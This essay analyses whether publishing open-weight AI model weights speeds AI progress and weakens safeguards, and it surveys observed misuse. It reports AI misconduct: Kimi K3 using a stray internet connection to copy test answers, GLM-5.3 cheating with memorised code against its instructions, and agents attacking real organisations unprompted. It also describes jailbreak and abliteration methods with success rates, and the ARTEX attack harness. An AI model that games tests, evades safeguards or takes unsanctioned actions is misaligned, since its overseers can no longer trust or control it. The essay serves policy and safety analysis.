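Releasing a model's weights lets more people build on it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. After the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, researchers elsewhere used them to build ControlNet, which lets a user fix the layout of a picture with a sketch or a pose.

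Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company behind the programming tool Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The company therefore did not have to train a large model from scratch. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) argues that open weights, together with open tools for further training, allow many more organisations to develop AI. If some of them find better methods, or build tools that make AI researchers faster, publishing model weights brings the AGI transition closer.

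Still, the count of Qwen derivatives overstates how much research is going on. Many are only compressed or slightly adjusted copies, and the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face do not advance AI. Anyone with an account can also do many useful experiments on a closed model without its weights, such as connecting it to software tools, giving it a memory or having several copies check each other's work.

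Weights also reveal little about how to train a model. Publishing them discloses the model's architecture (how the parts of the calculation fit together), but developers keep the practice tasks and failed experiments private, and usually the training data too. Even a researcher who understood the weights perfectly would not know how to produce a better model.

This missing knowledge has become more important. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Downloaders get the results of a developer's post-training but not the method. They can distil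 the downloaded model, which helps them catch up with it but not overtake the frontier.

Developers who publish weights often publish research too, which can help everyone. For Kimi K3, Moonshot used a technique called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this technique needed 20% less training computation to match an ordinary one, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, so a 20% saving is worth a little under three months of normal progress. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that Kimi K3 also has a component essentially the same as one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, so open developers appear to reuse each other's designs.

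Three months would be a large contribution from one technique, but probably not all of it reaches the frontier, because closed developers may already have an equally good technique. They don't disclose whether they do. Moonshot also published its experiments months before it released the weights of Kimi K3, and could have published them without ever releasing the model. The argument that publication speeds up AI research is therefore mostly about papers. A government that banned the release of weights but not papers would prevent only part of the speedup.

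### Whether free models cut the money for frontier research

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, thinks publishing model weights slows AI progress. After the release of Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage companies from investing in frontier AI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes the remark and calls open models the economic Achilles heel of the frontier companies, but adds that Ball personally supports open models. Ball also warned that if open models dominate, the result would be "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

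Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model that then earns $500 million a month after running costs, and that these earnings stop once a free open model is just as good. The company needs six months to recover its money. If open models catch up after four months, it loses $1 billion, and if they take seven, it gains $500 million. Investors who expected open models to catch up in four months would not fund the next model.

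In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replies that free substitutes don't necessarily deter investment. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, and it became the basis for Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Companies that made complementary products, such as phones and data centres, profited from having a free system to run on them. Stout also argues, against Ball, that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are valuable, and that if customers switch to free models, the extra ability was not worth its price.

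This second argument is weaker than it looks. A frontier model can be valuable for a few months and still not earn back its cost before a free model matches it. If developers stopped making such models, customers would lose something they had been willing to pay for. The comparison with Linux also leaves out how expensive frontier models are. Volunteers and companies could improve Linux a little at a time, but someone has to pay for a large training run before there is a frontier model to share.

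So far, though, most spending has stayed with the closed companies. According to Wing, Anthropic alone received 61% of the spending on Vercel's service with 32% of the tokens. Wing suggests that customers pay for the product around the model, including its memory, its tools and the trust of large companies, none of which comes with downloaded weights. If so, a free model that matches a closed one on a benchmark would take only part of its earnings, and the invented company above could survive a lag of four months. The evidence could change, since usage may shift before spending does. Ball has described a possible effect that nobody has yet measured, and his employer, OpenAI, would benefit if people believed in it.

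The American government takes the possibility seriously. In July, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government would impose trade restrictions on some Chinese AI companies to protect investment in American frontier models. Free models could also weaken a frontier company less directly. State of the Future's *The Once and Future Kimi* relays a view that the company's staff might leave to found start-ups that build on open weights. That would slow the company but might not slow AI research as a whole if the people who left kept working on it.

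Competition from free models can also speed up frontier development, because companies have to stay ahead of them to have anything to sell. Governments may also want to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Every strong Chinese release makes that lead look smaller. Qian argues that people wrongly treat the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that China is catching up at the frontier, and that the resulting anxiety becomes a constant argument against regulating the pace of AI development. If Qian is right, releasing open-weight models can speed up the transition even if it doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model.

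It is hard to say which of these effects is largest. Shared research helps, but most of that help does not depend on weights. The loss of profits has not yet appeared in the spending data, and the political effect is plausible but nobody has quantified it. Publishing weights probably changes when frontier companies reach AGI by months at most, and it is unclear whether they get there sooner or later as a result.

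### Whether a downloader can build a successor

The blogger Scott Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan in 2016 to publish its work, but is now neutral about open weights. In a closing note to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explains that people then expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to run a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, so people who download a model can use it but not improve it.

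This claim is too strong if taken literally, since Cursor improved on Kimi K2.5 for programming. But Alexander is right that few downloaders can afford to train a generally better model, which costs much more than adjusting one for a single kind of work.

A good enough model could help build its successor. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the usual account of how AI could improve itself. A company runs millions of copies of a system that matches the best human researchers, uses their discoveries to train a better system, and repeats the process. If developers published the weights of such a system, anyone could start the same loop.

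They could not all run it at the same speed. An eight-chip server would give its owner perhaps 140 artificial researchers, which is more than many companies employ. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas on, and every chip that runs a copy is unavailable for experiments. A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *f* of the research *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the research as a whole speeds up by

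1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If half of research time goes on thinking and writing code, and half on waiting for experiments, making the first half 12 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of about 1.8. Making it infinitely fast only doubles the pace. The 1.8 figure is close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, whose staff thought that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The match may well be a coincidence, since the even split is an assumption.

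The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because better researchers also choose better experiments. They may find methods that work on a small scale or need less computation, which would help a poor laboratory more than a rich one. However, a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so someone eventually has to pay for a large test.

Only downloaders who already have large clusters, such as cloud companies and some states, could therefore build a successor. A strong open-weight model would do much of the work of experts they would otherwise struggle to hire. China is the most important case, and writers disagree about how much its chips would let it do. Qian thinks the supply of advanced chips and memory is the real constraint and that China is far behind in both. Stout thinks the gap is narrowing and that weaker chips with plenty of electricity can still run very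 capable systems. Both could be right, since running a capable model takes fewer chips than training a better one fast enough to keep up with the frontier.

By the time an open-weight model could do the work of a good AI researcher, the closed companies would have been using such a model for months, and on more chips. Even a well-equipped downloader who used the open-weight model to build a successor would therefore probably not be the first to build a model of that kind. Downloaded models would matter more if the leading companies stopped developing stronger ones, whether by agreement or because a government made them. Other developers could then continue from the best published weights and would have time to catch up. However, they would have no new, stronger models from the leading companies to learn from, and after catching up they would have to pay for further progress themselves.

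## What publishing the weights takes out of the developer's hands

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, correct the model's faults and withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses some of these powers completely and keeps others only over users who cooperate. AI safety researchers often treat this loss as the main link between misuse and the AGI transition, because developers would need much the same powers to control far stronger systems.

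### Refusals and filters

During post-training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests, which builds a tendency to refuse into its weights. People who use a closed model can only try to get around its refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that changing a model so that it stops refusing takes little expertise or money. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one altered to remove its refusals.

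Only one person has to do this work, because others can download the result, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out on behalf of the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The paper adds that at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to fine-tune and run. That is more convincing for fine-tuning than for running, because a criminal group that downloads an already modified copy needs only the hardware, which it can rent for a few thousand dollars.

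Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous material, such as text about biological weapons. Users of a closed model can't switch its filters off, because they run on the company's computers. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this can be very valuable. An honest business may well use them, but someone planning harm will leave them off, and can also leave off any watermark that would identify a text or picture as AI-made.

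Once a model's weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without filters. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can apply its own filters.

### What monitoring can catch

A company that monitors accounts can piece together what someone has been doing for weeks, which is not possible with a filter that checks one request at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the most detailed public examples. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withholds their names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

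The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but this project was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised their locations and used a service that kept no record of what they wrote. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

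The classifier had already stopped the request, but only the investigation revealed the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude still helped edit the write-ups.

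In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help. A company can block one subject on its best model and leave the model available for everything else, but it can't do this once people run the model themselves.

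The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers. In about an hour, one customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposal was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep known catastrophic weapons from novices, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is to limit it to vetted users.

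It is unclear how serious these cases were. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons. Klein's more cautious reading fits the published evidence better. No one can tell how many similar users Anthropic missed.

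Monitoring therefore misses a lot of misuse even in a closed model, but it still led to a blocked request, an investigation and a warning to others. A developer cannot monitor a model that someone else runs privately, as another case in Anthropic's report shows. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, and also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it could not switch off the other model.

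### Updates and recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers then found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to install it.

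Most ordinary users have some reason to install a correction, but people who misuse a model have a reason not to. A jailbreak for a closed model may stop working as soon as the company notices it, while one that works on a downloaded copy will always work on that copy. An attacker can also try thousands of jailbreaks on a private machine without anyone seeing them.

Recalling a model is harder still once its weights are public. A developer can withdraw a closed model by no longer running it. If Hugging Face removes an open-weight model from its site, new users will have more trouble finding it, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. If a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both options available, because it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

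The developer therefore has to find out before publication what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Even a careful test measures only what people could do with the model at the time, before others build better tools around it.

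The danger from published weights can fade even though the weights can't be recalled. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, which makes the model much less useful to attackers. Protection against new diseases takes longer to develop, so a model that gives useful help with a pathogen could remain dangerous for years.

### Safeguards meant to survive publication

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusals can get it. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from the training text, so the model never learns the material. An attacker would then have to teach it the missing subject, which requires the right documents and enough expertise to choose them.

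*Deep Ignorance*, a study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, applied this idea to biology. Its filter checked documents in several stages and needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that this kind of filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. They also cite evidence that filtering makes it harder to teach open-weight models harmful behaviour from a few examples. However, the *Deep Ignorance* filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biologists.

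Filtering does not always work. Another group found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The reason the results differ is hard to determine because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering. A filter also has to recognise dangerous text in many languages, and larger models may need stricter filtering if they learn more from each document. The developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

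A user can also give a model some of the information that was filtered out of its training data, by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering is therefore probably better at stopping a novice, who doesn't know which papers matter, than an expert who does.

The method suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge belongs to specialised fields. A model can write letters, translate contracts and program well without knowing much virology. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last better than filtering out a narrow topic within it or a tendency such as rudeness, which appears in all kinds of text.

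Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. A model has to recognise a flaw in a program to repair it, and recognising the flaw is partway to exploiting it. Developers could remove attack code and hacking manuals from the training text, but they can't remove ordinary programming without ruining one of the model's most valuable uses. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

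Other methods work on a model that already has the knowledge. Unlearning is meant to erase selected knowledge from the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to arrange the weights so that later fine-tuning for harmful purposes has little effect. Özcan and colleagues report that critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but they think it is too early to dismiss them. Casper and colleagues don't expect any such method to give complete protection, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at best make undoing them onerous.

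Suppose tamper-resistant training raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $100 to $100,000. This would stop most individuals from removing them. But if one well-funded group paid the $100,000 and shared the modified model, everyone else could use it for free. The cost would therefore have to deter every group able to pay it and willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring most individuals. The protection would also become useless if another developer published an equally capable model without it.

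### From misuse to loss of control

Developers can also use each of these measures on a model that acts against their wishes. They can train it to behave well, block dangerous actions, and keep records of what it does. If something still goes wrong, they can retrain the model or shut it down. With a published model, whoever runs each copy decides whether to do any of this.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from early 2026, criticises Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* for overlooking that, even if Anthropic learned to control Claude perfectly, its methods would do nothing about open models that other people run with few or no controls. The essay argues that any plan for preventing an AI takeover that requires everyone to take precautions would therefore fail, because somebody will always run a model without them.

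The number of careless operators matters more than their share. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a very strong open-weight model and 99.9% of them take every precaution. Ten do not. If each of the *m* careless organisations has a chance *r* of losing control of its system in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^m.

With m = 10 and r = 5%, this comes to about 40%, compared with 5% for a single equally careless company. The failures would not be independent, however, because all the copies would share any fault in the original. That makes it more likely that none of the systems fail, but also that several fail together.

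Criminals who misuse a model want its safeguards gone, but most people who run a model want it to do as they ask. They have good reason to keep it under control, since they might be the first to suffer if it escaped. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't obviously make it more likely to try to escape. Still, some operators would skip precautions to save money, and a few might deliberately set a model loose.

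Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes frontier open-weight models, but the conclusion fairly describes the evidence so far. We can infer little from that evidence about future systems, because no published model has yet been capable enough to test the argument.

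### Two tests of Kimi K3

In August 2026 the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment. Frontier ran the test independently of the British institute AISI, using software that AISI makes freely available (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Frontier was testing how well Kimi could defend a computer system and had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model noticed it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded the answers to the test from there and read off the solution. "Broke out" overstates what happened, since the model used the connection Frontier had left on and did not break into anything.

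Frontier's head, Yaron Singer, said that the publicly available Kimi lacks guardrails and that this makes it "a very good hacking model", but the cheating shows only that Kimi would take a shortcut its testers had not intended. Closed models do that too. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped from tests and hacked real companies, which is clearly worse. But Frontier points out that those models were unreleased or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, while anybody could already download Kimi K3. Even if Moonshot corrected the fault in a later version, it could not make people stop using the old one.

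The institute's own findings on Kimi K3 come from a joint test with its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions no breakout. The testers found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write code that exploits flaws or to attack a simulated network. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, against a network that nobody was defending.

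This result is more relevant to misuse than Frontier's, because the model did what its testers asked. Kimi can sometimes attack a small, badly protected company once someone has given it a way in, and its built-in safeguards will not reliably prevent this. Neither test shows that open-weight models are more likely than closed ones to act against their operators' wishes.

### Would uncontrolled copies matter?

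It may seem unfair to blame open-weight models for lacking controls if nobody knows how to align an AI system (give it goals that match what people want). Closed models misbehave too. During a test by AISI, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attacked real people and organisations without being told to. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but knew of no harm outside the test, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

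Keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but it lets a company that can't trust its model limit what the model can reach, watch what it does and switch it off. These measures matter more when training is unreliable. If alignment were solved, publication would be less worrying, since a published model would behave well unless someone deliberately changed it.

Open weights could also help solve alignment. Some research into how models work inside requires access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in July 2026 that open models increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws. Amodei disagreed that open models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite "at least as likely", CBS News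 reports. Researchers could get much of the research benefit from models somewhat behind the frontier, provided what they learn also applies to stronger ones.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems escaping human control are a real concern, but doubts that copies spreading across the internet by themselves would gain much power. Ngo worries more about AI systems inside influential institutions. The cognitive power formula supports Ngo's view. On the earlier estimates, an escaped model would need 25,000 stolen eight-chip servers to run 3.5 million copies, the number that one large cluster can run. Stealing that many servers unnoticed would be very hard. A model that a government or bank uses already has computing power and access to important systems.

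But institutions can use open-weight models too. If a ministry downloads one and lets it handle important decisions, no outside developer can see what it does or correct it. Ngo's distinction is about where an AI system works, not whether open or closed models are safer there. An escaped system could also do great damage without gaining much power, for example by helping to release a dangerous pathogen. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger against fears of takeover than against fears of destruction.

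Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, worries less about open models for a different reason. In a reply quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he expects that by the time a minor laboratory publishes a really dangerous model, a government will have far stronger systems, which could probably find and stop any terrorists using it. The essay argues in response that this would require worldwide surveillance backed by military force, which no country could impose alone and nobody could set up in time.

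The surveillance might not have to cover every user, since running millions of copies takes large clusters that are hard to hide. But a small group working on a pathogen would need far less hardware and be much harder to find. Kokotajlo's answer also depends on whether governments can trust the systems that do the policing. If the first objection is right about how poorly aligned closed models are, relying on them for protection would itself be dangerous.

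## What misuse has been observed, and what it predicts about stronger models

People have used open-weight models to make large numbers of sexual images of children, and spies have used a model from an open-weight developer to attack governments and companies. There is no record of a major terrorist attack carried out with AI help. Test results look more alarming than the misuse observed so far, because testers measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

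### Computer intrusions

The largest recorded case began on 17 October 2026, when a Chinese-linked espionage group started using a program called ARTEX. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to the American security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers among the targets. ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a language model tools such as a command line and splits the work among several agents. It mostly used DeepSeek as its model. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

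CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations and had installed backdoors there. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a figure of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Nine is the safer figure, but it is probably too low.

The agents used familiar techniques. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent keys copied from the body's mail server in 2022, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. The keys still worked because apparently nobody had changed them in four years. The new element was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typing commands used to manage up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

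It is unclear whether the group downloaded the model. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access through its own service, and ARTEX called on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Running the model privately would not have been hard. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. An eight-chip server of the kind described earlier, running a model with 52 billion active parameters, needs

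(2 × 52 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^9) / (12 × 10^15) ≈ 12,000 seconds

to read that much, or a little under three and a half hours. Long texts take some extra computation, which this leaves out.

Other attackers use ARTEX too. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions that CrowdStrike thinks was probably the work of one person in China. Microsoft linked another campaign to a group called Storm-0940, which in several cases gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. Google has seen extortion gangs use ARTEX. ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a paid edition.

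CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. This is only one company's count over two months, and some of the increase may have come from investigators learning to recognise the tools attackers used.

The Russian security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an AI agent, which secured lasting access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. The attackers controlled the administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent. The model is unidentified, so this can't count as misuse of an open-weight model, but it shows which parts of an intrusion people still did themselves.

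Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", people who run attack tools they could not have written. CrowdStrike attributes the same campaign to a state-linked group. Both could be right, because an operator with a good harness needs less skill. Anthropic's investigators had already noticed something similar among people who misused AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports patterns that challenge the common assumption that attackers' technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are.

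### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, reported that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and biology tasks SaferAI gave it. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw over many steps.

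The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how a request is worded rather than on the work it involves. A criminal could then avoid a refusal by leaving out the criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell how much they would help anyone.

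GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. One was ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. A difference of six attempts could easily be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports both figures and notes that all the tests took place in isolated environments.

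Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks from an internal test that required taking full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and at a cost of $20.40.

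Tom's Hardware estimates that $20.40 buys between 100 and 300 million tokens at Z.ai's prices. At that rate, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in one intrusion would cost roughly $100 to $300.

Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards 64% of the time with a deceptive role-play prompt and 92% of the time by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. After they abliterated the model, it refused only 6% of harmful requests.

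Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and was preparing to list its shares when it published them. It also chose which tests to run and which of its own models to compare. But others have confirmed the main point. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so the near-tie with Mythos Preview does not mean open models had caught up with the best closed models.

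In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly cheated by writing out code it had memorised, which its instructions forbade. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. An attacker doesn't care whether a model cheats, but memorised code is of little use against a flaw that nobody has written about.

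Test scores are a poor guide to which models attackers use. When Vapor Panda started its campaign, GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months and was the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but the group mostly used DeepSeek. One version of DeepSeek scored zero on Anthropic's hardest test, but attackers who use old passwords and known flaws do not need a model that can invent a new exploit.

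### Sexual images of children

There is direct evidence that people use AI to make child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed, studied a single dark-web forum in 2023. Its report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted there in one month. IWF analysts assessed about 11,000 of these and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Most of the criminal images were realistic enough to be treated like photographs under that law. Offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline without any company noticing. Some had fine-tuned models on pictures of real victims to produce new images of them.

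AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse came later. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Some may come from closed services, and the number depends partly on where the IWF looks, but changes in searching are unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase. Offenders had wanted such videos all along, and the number jumped once video models became good enough.

### Biology

Public reports describe scientists whose work with Claude, a closed model, might have supported weapons development, but they describe no biological attack carried out with AI help. The best evidence on how much a model helps comes from an experiment.

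Hong and colleagues (February 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two nearly equal groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group.

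Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial this small would more likely than not have missed it. The researchers also pooled results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit, which would matter if many people tried.

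Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, but the existing trial has become more relevant to open-weight models because they have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests.

Tests run only on a computer are harder to interpret. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites a well-known 2022 case in which a model called MegaSyn proposed a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. This showed that a specialised model can suggest poisons, but anyone who wanted to use one would still have to make it safely.

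### How much harm open weights add

Some of the recorded harm would have happened anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a way to work out how much. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who attacks whom, and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the existing risk, which is the harm these people could do without open-weight models.
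3. List the defences that already exist against this threat.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm that existing tools could not do and existing defences would not stop.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The result is a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with open-weight models − expected harm without them.

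The baseline for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models should include the search engines, stolen passwords and closed models that attackers would still have without them. People often wrongly use a world with no AI as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

In the Vapor Panda case, the threat is a small espionage team that attacks hundreds of organisations at once. The risk was already considerable because the group had targeted governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021 without AI agents, as far as CrowdStrike knows. One existing defence, changing old keys, would have blocked the route into the Greek mail server.

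With AI, the operators worked much faster and reached into new sectors, including pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy. According to the CrowdStrike report quoted in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, the agents probably let one operator attack more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

It is unclear how much of this misuse depended on open weights. According to iTnews, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that attackers abuse companies' access to AI models, and that one campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Open weights let users avoid refusals and bans, but the biology platform that returned to Claude within days of its ban suggests that these may be little more than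 a nuisance to a determined group.

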